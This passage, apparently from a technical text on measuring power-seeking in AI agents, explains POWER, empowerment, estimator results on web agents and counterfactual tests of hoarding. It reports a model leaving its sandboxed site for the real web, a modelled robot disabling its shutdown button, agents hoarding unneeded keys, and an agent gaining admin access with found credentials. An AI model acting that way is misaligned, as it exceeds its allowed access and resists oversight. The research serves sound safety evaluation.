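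A simulator can create a Dreamland by accident. Suppose it records which of nine bays the agent parks in when it declines to trade, but not when it trades. "Nothing" then becomes nine end states. The 12-crate agent's POWER after a demand of 10 rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and the 20-crate agent's from 0.75 to 0.92. The gap shrinks from 0.25 to less than 0.02, although both agents hold the same number of crates as before. The remedy is to draw one reward for each meaningfully different outcome, so that all nine bays share the same reward.

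*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that seeking power in this sense only means getting into a better position to achieve one's goals, which might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales. POWER doesn't account for what the agent is actually trying to do, so crates the task doesn't justify add as much to POWER as crates it does, if they open up the same end states.

Turner later rejected this line of research and regretted the thousands of hours spent on it. In an online exchange with Krakovna about the 2023 result, Turner objected that trained networks don't in practice learn a reward function and maximise it. The evidence came from a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network tended to head for that corner, but also went after cheese when it was close. Turner had predicted roughly this behaviour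 from what training had reinforced. Choosing at random among all the reward functions that fit the training record would have given almost no reason to expect it, since nearly all of them assign arbitrary values to unfamiliar mazes.

Krakovna agreed that such a draw can't predict behaviour in general, but said it can still predict a tendency to avoid shutdown. She also expected the kind of learned motivations Turner described to produce some power-seeking. Another participant argued that a network can act optimally for a reward function without representing one. Turner replied that one can almost always find such a function after the fact, and that finding one doesn't help predict what the network will do next.

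Turner's objection is strong against forecasts but much weaker against the map. The 20-crate agent's leftovers are enough to buy two machines whether its network contains a reward function, a bundle of habits or something else. The objection does apply to the version of POWER for imperfect agents, because the tester needs to know which policy the agent would follow for each new goal. Inferring a reward function from past behaviour and extrapolating from it would repeat the mistake Turner describes, so it is better to give the agent the new goals and watch what it does.

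## Measuring empowerment, the influence of actions on future states

POWER depends on the distribution of goals the tester picks. Empowerment avoids that choice by measuring only how far an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as a measure of control for agents of any kind.

### From mutual information to capacity

A fair coin toss carries 1 bit of uncertainty, N equally likely outcomes carry log₂ N bits, and an outcome known in advance carries none. The *mutual information* between an action A and a later state S′ is the uncertainty about the state that disappears once one knows the action:

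$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A).$$

Here H(S′) is the uncertainty about S′ before seeing the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first term is large when the agent reaches many different states, and the second is small when its actions have predictable results.

Suppose the warehouse agent has ten crates after delivery and chooses at random between no trade, one machine and two machines. An observer who hasn't seen the choice faces three equally likely end states, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the choice removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1.58 bits. It would be 1.5 bits if the agent declined to trade half the time and split the other half evenly between one machine and two. If the agent always took two machines, it would be zero, because the observer would already know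 the end state.

*Empowerment* is the highest mutual information that any mix of actions could produce from a given state:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Information theorists call this maximum the *capacity* of a channel. Here the channel is the environment, its inputs are actions and its outputs are future states. The mix p(a) is used only to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do. In a deterministic world, the best mix makes every reachable outcome equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

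| Crates left | Reachable end states | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 to 14 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 15 or more | 4 | 2 |

After a demand of 10, the 12-crate agent has 0 bits of empowerment and the 20-crate agent has 1.58. Averaged over all three levels of demand, the figures are 0 and 1.44. Each new end state adds less than the one before, as with POWER, but the logarithm has no upper limit, so empowerment is still clearly higher with a thousand options than with a hundred.

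An unreliable option adds much less to empowerment than a reliable one. Suppose an agent has five crates and the trading counter fails half the time, leaving the agent with nothing. Empowerment falls by about two thirds, from 1 bit to 0.32, while the gain in POWER from having the second option falls by exactly half. Calculating empowerment when outcomes involve chance usually requires the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between computing how likely each outcome is under the current mix of actions and shifting the mix towards actions with more distinctive outcomes, until the result stops changing.

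The tester also has to decide whether to measure *open-loop* empowerment, where the agent fixes its actions in advance, or *closed-loop* empowerment, where it can react to events. After buying 20 crates but before seeing the demand, an agent has an empowerment of 1.31 bits if it must fix its trade in advance, because an order for two machines fails on one day in four, and 1.44 bits if it can wait to see the demand. The closed-loop version suits trained agents better, since most of them observe the world as they act.

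### Effective empowerment

Capacity describes a state. *Effective empowerment* describes an agent, because it replaces the best mix of actions with the agent's own policy. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[I(A;S_*\mid s)\big],$$

where the average runs over the states the agent visits. S_* is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and each further step ahead is less likely than the last by a factor of γ.

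Effective empowerment has a serious flaw as a measure of acquisitiveness, although it looks like the better measure of a trained agent. An action can't carry more information than there is uncertainty about the action. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, that uncertainty is zero, and so is effective empowerment. An agent that buys 20 crates and always trades for as many machines as it can scores zero, as would one that buys 20,000. An agent that buys 17 crates will always have between five and nine left, enough for one machine. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to trade, it scores 1 bit, more than either of the others.

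Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the information an agent's behaviour actually generates never exceeds its closed-loop empowerment. They split that information into a part that comes from the agent having different goals on different occasions and a part that comes from randomness in how it pursues each goal. An agent that pursues a goal efficiently usually acts with little randomness, so the second part tends to vanish as the agent improves.

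The first part depends on whether the tester records the instruction as part of the state. Suppose the tester tells the 20-crate agent to finish with nothing, one machine or two machines, each equally often, and the agent always obeys. After a demand of 10, its effective empowerment is 1.58 bits if the recorded state leaves out the instruction and zero if the state includes it. A competent agent's score therefore depends a good deal on how varied its instructions were.

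### Disagreements with POWER

In the warehouse after delivery, empowerment and POWER always rank the agents the same way, because both depend only on the number of reachable end states. In an appendix to their paper on POWER, Turner and colleagues give small examples where the two measures give conflicting results, and argue that POWER's results are more sensible.

Their first complaint is that the original version of empowerment is calculated exactly n steps ahead, but nothing in the agent's situation determines n. The choice can matter however large n becomes. For example, suppose a forklift starting at a depot can visit either of two bays, but must return to the depot after each visit. Its empowerment is 1 bit when n is odd, because it could be in either bay, and 0 bits when n is even, because it must be at the depot. The value keeps alternating as n increases, whereas POWER converges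 to a limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

The other complaint is that a count of states at one moment doesn't capture how today's choice limits tomorrow's. Suppose an agent spends today in one of two rooms and tomorrow in one of two others. In one building, each of today's rooms leads to a different single room tomorrow, while in a second building, each leads to both. Empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon in both buildings, but the agent can always choose the best room on both days only in the second. POWER is therefore higher in the second building when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

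Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring influence over whole trajectories instead of single states could fix empowerment. The version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use does this, and it assigns 2 bits to the second building and 1 bit to the first. But trajectories also differ in ways that don't matter. Reaching the same goal one step later counts as a different outcome, and the total can grow with every step the agent is free to move.

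### Influence over things that don't matter

Irrelevant influence is a problem even without trajectories. If a warehouse has two light switches that the agent can set as it likes, the 12-crate agent has 2 bits of empowerment, more than a 20-crate agent in a warehouse without switches. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) makes the same point with a short proof about an agent that has m bits of empowerment over a meaningless variable but learns nothing about the hidden variable that matters.

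Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant that tries to maximise a person's empowerment could block all of that person's goals. In their example, the person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can block all four goals and let the person flip any of seven useless switches, one per step. The person then has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. The assistant could instead freeze the switches and make every goal attainable, but it would choose the first option because this one gives only 3.70 bits.

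Subtracting a baseline partly protects the tester. Empowerment adds up over independent choices, so if both agents have the same ten light switches, each gains 10 bits and the difference after a demand of 10 is still 1.58 bits. POWER doesn't add up this way. If every combination of switch settings and end state had an independent random reward, both agents' POWER would be close to the maximum of 1 and would differ by less than 0.001.

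The protection fails when the extra detail depends on the trade. The simulator described earlier records which of nine bays the agent parks in, but only if it declines to trade. The 12-crate agent then has nine outcomes and the 20-crate agent has eleven, so the difference shrinks from 1.58 bits to 0.29. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends that researchers report how coarsely they divide outcomes and keep the division fixed when they compare systems. This makes comparisons consistent, but researchers must still decide whether different bays count as different outcomes.

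### An estimator for agents that read and write text

Computing effective empowerment exactly means counting how often each action leads to each later state. This is nearly impossible with text, because different sentences can describe the same state and a counting program treats each one as a new state. Song and colleagues built an estimator called EELMA that learns to recognise related descriptions.

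Each training example comes from a recording of the agent at work and consists of an observation o, the action a that followed, and a later observation o_* from the same run. A language model turns these texts into lists of numbers. Two scoring functions then learn *contrastively*, by picking the true later observation out of a batch that also contains observations from other runs. The function f is given o and a, while g is given only o.

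If knowing the action makes the true continuation easier to pick out, the action must carry information about it. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(o,a,o_*)-g(o,o_*)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*\mid o)}\right].$$

The approximation is exact only in the limit of perfect training and unlimited false examples. Otherwise it leaves a bias of unknown sign.

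Song and colleagues checked EELMA on text versions of two puzzles small enough for exact counting. One was a grid with boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between three rods. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the exact values was between 0.80 and 0.94. The estimates also made intuitive sense. An agent walled in by fixed boxes scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest.

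When another language model reworded the grid observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. The results for the reworded Tower of Hanoi are less clear, because one table lists EELMA's error as 0.127 bits, but an appendix lists its average estimate as 0.025 bits when the exact value was 0.295. An estimator that ranks states well can still be badly wrong about the size of a score, so a tester shouldn't treat a difference of a few tenths of a bit as exact.

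### Results on websites and customer service

Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a stand-in for general ability. They argue that if rewards are distributed at random over all states, an agent with more influence should do better on average. They tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding a product's price range. On three of the four sites, empowerment estimates rose with discounted reward (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page.

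Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the number of different pages the agent visited, reached at most 0.16. Discounted reward favours speed, which affects the comparison. On the imitation of Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o 15 of 106, but GPT-4o needed fewer steps, and its estimated empowerment was 0.71 bits against 0.39 for o3.

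Qwen2.5-32B had a higher empowerment estimate on the Reddit site than its poor task results would suggest. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the imitation site for external addresses, most often the real Reddit. The variety of these outside pages raised the estimate, but the pages were no use for the tasks. Song and colleagues consider this a failure of the estimate as a measure of ability. The estimate might still help detect agents that go beyond their allotted access, though the destinations suggest that this model was more likely confusing the copy with the original than looking for a way out.

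The other failure came from τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests by calling software tools. On airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3 to 7 percent of the time, the order reversed. Smaller models invented many invalid tool calls, and each kind of mistake produced a different error message. This counts as influence under the definition of mutual information, because the action determines what appears next, but it gives the agent nothing it could keep or use.

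### The login case

In the experiment closest to measuring acquisition, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the WebArena shop's administration site, so agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. GPT-4o without memory failed all 20 of its attempts, and GPT-4o-mini never logged in.

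Averaged over runs, typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, where valid entries averaged 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112. The gap for usernames was 0.204 bits, but with only 22 invalid usernames it could easily be chance. A valid username also doesn't give access until the correct password is entered.

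EELMA had no labels marking logging in as important, so the result suggests a way to find moments when an agent gains access without listing them in advance. However, the method depends on the agent sometimes failing, because it scores an action by comparing what follows it with what usually follows from the same situation. Suppose a valid password leads to pages that nothing else leads to, and the agent types a valid one with probability p. Typing a valid password then scores log₂(1/p). GPT-4o typed 244 valid passwords and 265 invalid ones, so p was about 0.48 and the action could score at most about 1.06 bits. An agent that got the password right 19 times in 20 would score at most 0.07 bits, and one that never failed would score zero, so the method would miss the most capable intruder.

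To avoid this, a tester can save the state just before the login and run the environment forward from there with each available action, including ones the agent wouldn't choose. The capacity of that state, and of the state after a successful login, doesn't depend on the agent's habits. The tester can check separately whether the agent logs in.

### Ability and disposition

The administration tasks required the login, so the agents that logged in took only the access they needed, and their surplus was zero. The jump in the score reflects a gain in control, but the score doesn't measure whether that gain was excessive. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment need not mean an agent is power-seeking, and suggest using the estimates for preliminary screening.

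A more general difficulty is that effective empowerment is a proxy for ability, which makes it hard to use for judging disposition. When Song and colleagues dropped the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. The boxes and the rules had not changed. The agent had become worse at navigating the grid, and there is no reason to think it had become less acquisitive. Ranking models by this score would tend to put strong models above weak ones, whatever they do with spare access.

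To test an agent's disposition, the tester needs a comparison that holds its ability constant. One option is to give the same agent some tasks that need the administrator's page and others that don't, with the credentials equally easy to find. Logging in on the tasks that need the page shows that the agent can do so, and logging in on the others too is evidence that it takes access it doesn't need, although it could also have a habit of logging in everywhere.

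Capacity is more useful for an agent with known holdings. Measured by capacity, with the best task policy as the baseline, the 20-crate agent scores 1.44 bits no matter how predictable its trades are.

### Measuring the power of people nearby

Some researchers measure the empowerment of the humans around an agent instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which Heitzig and Potham published in 2025, describes a robot whose only objective is to increase human power, without knowing what any human wants. For each goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates the probability V(s, g) that the person would attain it from state s. The person's power, in bits, is

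$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, the same as their empowerment.

The two measures differ when chance or human error is involved. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, with four different results in all. The choice determines which pair of results is possible, so empowerment is 1 bit. But even the right choice gives each result a probability of only 1/2, so the sum is four times 1/4, and W is 0 bits. Adding options can also reduce W, because people make more mistakes when they have many options. For a person of moderate accuracy in Heitzig and Potham's model (e to the power β, with β = 2), W is highest with about six options, while empowerment would keep rising with every option added.

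*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a later version of the theory, derives a similar formula from axioms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the power measure with empowerment in 50,000 randomly generated states with eight actions and five outcomes each. They converted the power measure into a guaranteed minimum for how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. Within an environment, this minimum and empowerment ranked the states similarly but far from identically, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.58 (1 would be perfect agreement). The environments had no irrelevant switches, which favoured agreement.

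Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

### Gaining power as a by-product

A robot with this objective can still end up with more power than the person it serves. Heitzig and Potham call this *inadvertent power seeking* and illustrate it with a row of boxes that only the robot can open. Each box contains switches that control separate features of the world, but fewer than half have labels a human can read. The robot hands over the readable switches because that increases the person's power, and keeps the rest because handing over useless switches would delay the next box. If every box held ten switches, four of them readable, then after five boxes the person would have 20 switches and the robot 30, a 10-bit advantage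 for the robot.

The robot's objective does not reward it for having control, and in this version it never operates the switches it keeps. A tester who saw only its rising empowerment might wrongly conclude that it wanted power. Resistance to shutdown can mislead a tester in the same way. Under most settings of the model in the 2026 paper, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot could no longer help anyone.

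The example also shows a weakness in using the best task policy as the baseline. That policy keeps the 30 switches too, so the robot would score zero against it. A plain count of surplus would include all 30, since the robot doesn't need them for its task. It holds them only because getting rid of them takes time.

An experimenter could help show why an agent keeps things by changing the task so that keeping each switch delays the opening of the next box more than handing it over does. The robot in the example would then give the switches away, whereas an agent that valued control for its own sake might keep them despite the delay.

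Heitzig and Potham say in a footnote that it is debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if humans become more powerful along with it. The 30 switches are surplus either way, and the robot could use them if its objective later changed.

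## Valuing holdings by removing them

Reachability, POWER and empowerment all leave the task out. A tester can bring it back by measuring the *counterfactual value* of the agent's holdings, which is the expected task reward lost when some of them disappear. In a simulator, one pauses a run, makes two copies of the environment, deletes the holdings from one copy, and lets both run on. For a state s and holdings h,

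$$\Delta_h(s)=V(s)-V(s\ominus h),$$

where s ⊖ h is the same state without h, and V is the expected task reward from that point on. Coins already spent don't matter, because both copies have spent them. Adding holdings works the same way and shows what an agent lacks. Two more crates would bring an agent with 8 crates another 7.5 coins of expected revenue.

Before demand appears, a crate is worth its selling price times the chance that a customer takes it.

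| Crate | Chance of a sale | Expected revenue (coins) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 8th | 1 | 5 each |
| 9th and 10th | 3/4 | 3.75 each |
| 11th and 12th | 1/4 | 1.25 each |
| 13th to 20th | 0 | 0 |

Taking crates 11 and 12 from the 12-crate agent therefore loses 2.5 coins. Taking the last eight from the 20-crate agent loses nothing.

The result depends on when the holding is removed. Once customers have ordered 10 crates, crates 11 and 12 are of no use to the task, so testing then would make a sensible reserve look useless. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a world in which a holding loses value during the run. Agents gather apples and can pick up shields against monsters, and a collision destroys both the shield and the monster. In long episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Removing shields early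 in a run could reduce the number of apples the agent gathers, but removing them after the last monster has gone would not.

As with reachability, both copies should face the same demand. About 300 pairs of runs are then enough to reduce the standard error on the 2.5-coin figure to 0.25, compared with about 1,100 pairs if demand is independent. If a tank of fuel matters on only one day in a thousand, 300 runs have about a three-in-four chance of missing that day, and the fuel will then look worthless. It is better to start some runs on the rare day and weight them by its probability.

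### Fixed policy, best policy and learned value

V can mean the reward the agent gets if it keeps its current policy, the reward it would get under the best policy for its new situation, or the reward its learned value function predicts.

The first two agree when the agent can buy only once. If the supplier instead stays open until demand appears, the agent can replace what it lost.

| After the removal | Loss from taking 2 of 12 crates | Loss from taking 8 of 20 crates |
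|---|---|---|
| The agent never reorders | 2.5 | 0 |
| The agent refills to its usual stock | 2 | 8 |
| The best policy takes over | 2 | 0 |

The best policy rebuys crates 11 and 12, because they cost 2 coins and bring in 2.5. It doesn't rebuy the 20-crate agent's eight, which will never sell. If that agent refills its stock, it spends 8 coins on them, and a tester who saw only the drop in profit might conclude that they were valuable. It is better to report revenue and spending separately. The gap between the agent's loss and the best policy's loss shows how much the agent pays to keep holdings that don't help with the task.

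The learned value function is the easiest to read. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, called the *critic*, to predict future reward, and a tester can feed it the state with and without the crates. But the critic may be wrong about both the reward and the agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the predicted value, but being near the end of the level made a large difference.

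The critic didn't predict the agent's behaviour either. It gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, but when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. A critic's values are therefore best treated as a clue about training. If the critic puts a high value on the thirteenth crate, the agent may have trained in an environment where customers sometimes ordered thirteen.

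### Worthless for the task, useful for other goals

A task value of zero doesn't by itself suggest acquisitiveness, because the agent might be surrounded by empty pallets that no one has cleared away. A large drop in POWER isn't enough either, because taking administrator access from an agent that maintains servers would make it worse at almost any goal, including its own.

Together, the two readings say more. When demand is 10, removing eight crates beforehand lowers the 20-crate agent's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2.

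| Removal before demand appears | Expected revenue lost | POWER lost, if demand is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Crates 11 and 12 from the 12-crate agent | 2.5 | 0 |
| The last eight from the 20-crate agent | 0 | 0.25 |

The eight crates don't help the agent with the job it was given, but they would help it do other things. This combination is what worries people about accumulation. Crates 11 and 12 help with the given job but wouldn't help the agent do other things.

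The tester should remove holdings in small steps. If the tester took ten crates from the 20-crate agent at once, the agent would lose 2.5 coins and 0.25 of POWER, and all ten crates would seem useful for everything. Taking them one at a time shows that the agent loses nothing with the first eight crates, only with the next two.

Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, has holdings of this kind. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same environment and adds a second reward function that also rewards picking up keys. In a level with ten keys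 and three chests, a fourth key is worthless under the original reward function but worth a detour under the second. Calculating an object's value under both reward functions shows which could explain the agent's collecting, provided the tester has thought of the right alternative. POWER helps when the tester hasn't, because it averages over many reward functions.

### Option value

Crates 11 and 12 are worth holding because the agent doesn't yet know whether it will need them. Economists use the term "option value" for the part of a value that comes from being able to decide later.

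Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, found that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues preservation when damage is permanent and better information is on its way. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that a planner can develop now or later. Development can't be undone. A planner who waits will learn how much the land is worth developed (A) and preserved (B), and can then choose the better use. A planner who must settle the matter today can only compare averages. The *option value* is the difference:

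$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,B)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[A],\,\mathbb{E}[B]\big).$$

Option value as Arrow, Fisher and Henry define it is never negative, because a choice made with more information is at least as good on average as the same choice made with less. Fisher distinguishes it from an older concept, also called option value, which can be negative and, unlike the newer one, depends on risk aversion. To avoid confusion, many economists call the Arrow, Fisher and Henry version *quasi-option value*.

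In a modified version of the warehouse, a dealer will buy any spare crate for 1 coin, before or after demand is known. The agent has three plans for crate 11.

| Plan | If demand is 12 (probability 1/4) | If demand is 8 or 10 (3/4) | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to the dealer now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commit to keeping it for customers | 5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Wait, then decide | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The better of the two commitments is worth 1.25, so the option value is 0.75. Crate 13 has no option value, because no customer will ever want it and the agent gets 1 coin for it whether it sells now or later.

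The dealer also changes what a plain removal measures. Removing eight crates now costs the 20-crate agent 8 coins, since it could have sold them. A tester can correct for this by paying the agent the dealer's price for each crate removed. Then losing crate 11 costs the agent 1 coin and losing crate 13 costs it nothing, as it should.

The option value depends on the sale being hard to reverse, so agents in a market that never closes have little need to keep things just in case. If the agent could sell crate 11 today and buy it back for 1 coin after seeing the demand, it would again expect 2 coins, and keeping the crate would gain it nothing.

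### Two definitions that can disagree

Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to a firm that can build a factory now or wait a period to see where prices settle. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), a forerunner of the book, notes that with most investments the firm can't get its money back but can delay spending it. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the best the firm can do when it can wait, minus the best it can do when it must invest now or never.

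Fisher argued that quasi-option value and Dixit–Pindyck option value are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, extends a result by Mensink and Requate to show that they can differ. Quasi-option value is the value of new information to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit–Pindyck option value is what someone gains from being allowed to wait, which is zero if acting immediately is better anyway. Fisher's derivation cancels the value of acting now from both sides of a subtraction, which is valid only when acting now is the best choice on neither side.

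Both definitions give 0.75 for crate 11 when the dealer offers 1 coin. Suppose the dealer offers more today but will still pay only 1 coin tomorrow.

| Dealer's offer today | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck option value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

The Dixit–Pindyck version is safer for judging whether an agent was right to keep something. An agent that turns down 3 coins for a crate worth 2 has made a mistake, even though the information it is waiting for has some value.

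### Flexibility when goals may change

In the examples so far, the agent knows its goal but not the demand. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied uncertainty about the goal itself. A person chooses a menu now and picks one item from it later. Someone who prefers flexibility never ranks a menu below a part of it, and may prefer two menus combined to either alone. Kreps proved that, under one further condition, such a person chooses as if unsure of their future tastes. The value of a menu is then the sum, over possible tastes, of the value of its best item under each taste.

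POWER has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes. An agent with ten leftover crates can wait to learn its goal and then pick the best of three end states, which is worth 3/4 on average. If it had to pick before learning its goal, it would expect 1/2. Removing the eight crates lowers POWER by 0.25. This difference is therefore an option value too, but it concerns goals the agent might be given rather than orders it might receive. The eight crates have no option value for meeting demand, so if nobody is going to give the agent a new goal, they have no option value that the task could justify.

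### Testing whether an agent acquires something for its later use

Removing an agent's holdings shows what they are worth but not why the agent acquired them. Some research on causality and AI studies the agent's reasons, usually by drawing a diagram with arrows from the agent's decision, through the things it affects, to its reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X. Roughly, the incentive exists if the agent's decision can change its expected reward through X alone. The test is whether expected reward changes when X takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while the actual decision keeps all its other effects. In the warehouse, suppose the agent pays for 12 crates but finds only the 10 it would have had after a smaller order. Its profit falls from 38 coins to 35.5, so there is an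 incentive to control the stock. The difference is the same 2.5 coins as before, because this counterfactual amounts to removing two crates. If the agent pays for 12 and finds 20, its profit doesn't change.

They also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when an unbroken path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. Demand fails this test because buying crates doesn't affect what customers order, although the agent would gain if it could make them order 12 crates every day (in the paper's terms, demand has *value of control*). Machines fail it too, because no arrow runs from them to the task's coins. An agent that bought crates to get machines would therefore have to be pursuing something other than the task reward.

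The diagram contains the same path through the stock of crates whether the agent buys 12 or 20, so it can't be used to distinguish a reserve from a hoard. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria don't compare the strength of incentives. Their definition also concerns optimal policies rather than the agent being tested.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for a particular agent to intend an outcome of its action. The agent intends the outcome if another action would be just as good for it once that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants intending them to grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, because it could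 skip that step if the beans were guaranteed.

Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U\ \text{with}\ Y\ \text{fixed as under}\ \pi\big]$$

and no smaller set would do. Here U is the agent's utility according to its own view of the world. The test also picks out the circumstances in which the agent intends an outcome. Buying 10 crates earns 37.5 coins on average, slightly less than the 38 from buying 12. If a 10-crate order were guaranteed to leave 12 crates on the floor on busy days, it would earn 40. So the agent buys 12 crates in order to have 12 on busy days. No guarantee is needed for quiet days, and the four crates left over then are a side effect.

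The task reward doesn't explain why the agent buys 20 crates, because buying 12 is already better for the task without any guarantee. The agent must have a different utility, be mistaken about demand, or not be choosing for reasons. Since a tester seldom knows what an agent wants or believes, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test, in which the tester guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does.

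*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds a test of whether an agent values something for its own sake. The test cuts every effect the thing has on anything else, then checks whether the agent still responds to changes in how the thing can be obtained. The table applies both ideas to four agents that all buy 20 crates. It assumes that each agent learns of the change before buying.

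| Change | Mistaken about demand | Wants two machines | Values crates in themselves | Buys 20 out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else fills all the orders, and the agent still gets paid | Buys none | Buys 10 | Still buys | Buys 20 |
| Two machines arrive whatever it buys | Buys 20 | Buys 12 | Buys 20 | Buys 20 |
| Crates have no further use | Buys none | Buys none | Still buys | Buys 20 |

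To separate the last two agents, the tester can keep crates useless and then deliver none in return for coins. The agent that values crates stops paying, while the agent with the habit keeps ordering 20.

### Frozen policies and language models

Most agents trained by reinforcement learning can't read a notice saying that someone else will fill the orders. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a policy is frozen after training and generally won't adapt if the effects of its actions change. The training process would produce a different policy, so under their definition it counts as an agent, while the finished policy usually doesn't. A frozen policy may look like the agent with the habit in every row of the table, whatever led to its purchases during training. Retraining it under each change would show what the training process responds to, but the tester would be studying a new policy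 each time.

The behavioural test still works when the policy can see the change. Ward and colleagues apply it to the CoinRun results. The agent went on to the end of the level even when the coin was placed right in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its route. Agents trained with coins in varied places changed course for the coin.

Language models can respond to a change described in words. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, now an old model, to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". An agent that gathers crates only as a means to something else should likewise stop gathering them when it has enough for its purpose.

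These were single demonstrations, and one went wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the added sentence named the explosive, or the sentence may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Under either reading, the intervention changed more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee.

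### Practical faults of removal

Removal can put an agent into a situation it never met in training. An agent that always had 20 crates may behave strangely with 12 and lose revenue for that reason. The Keys and Chests agent, for example, was sometimes distracted by the pictures of its own keys in a corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. Taking away its surplus keys might even raise its reward. To check for such effects, the tester can measure the best policy's loss from the same removal. If the best policy loses nothing and the agent loses a lot, the agent is handling the new situation badly, perhaps only because it keeps rebuying. The tester can also keep removals within the range of stocks the agent had in training.

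Some holdings have to be valued together. Suppose the warehouse agent has two access cards, either of which opens the storeroom, and it can't deliver anything without one. Removing one card at a time gives each a value of zero, but removing both loses all 50 coins of expected revenue. If the door needs both cards, removing either one loses 50 coins, so adding the separate results values the pair at 100 coins when it is worth 50.

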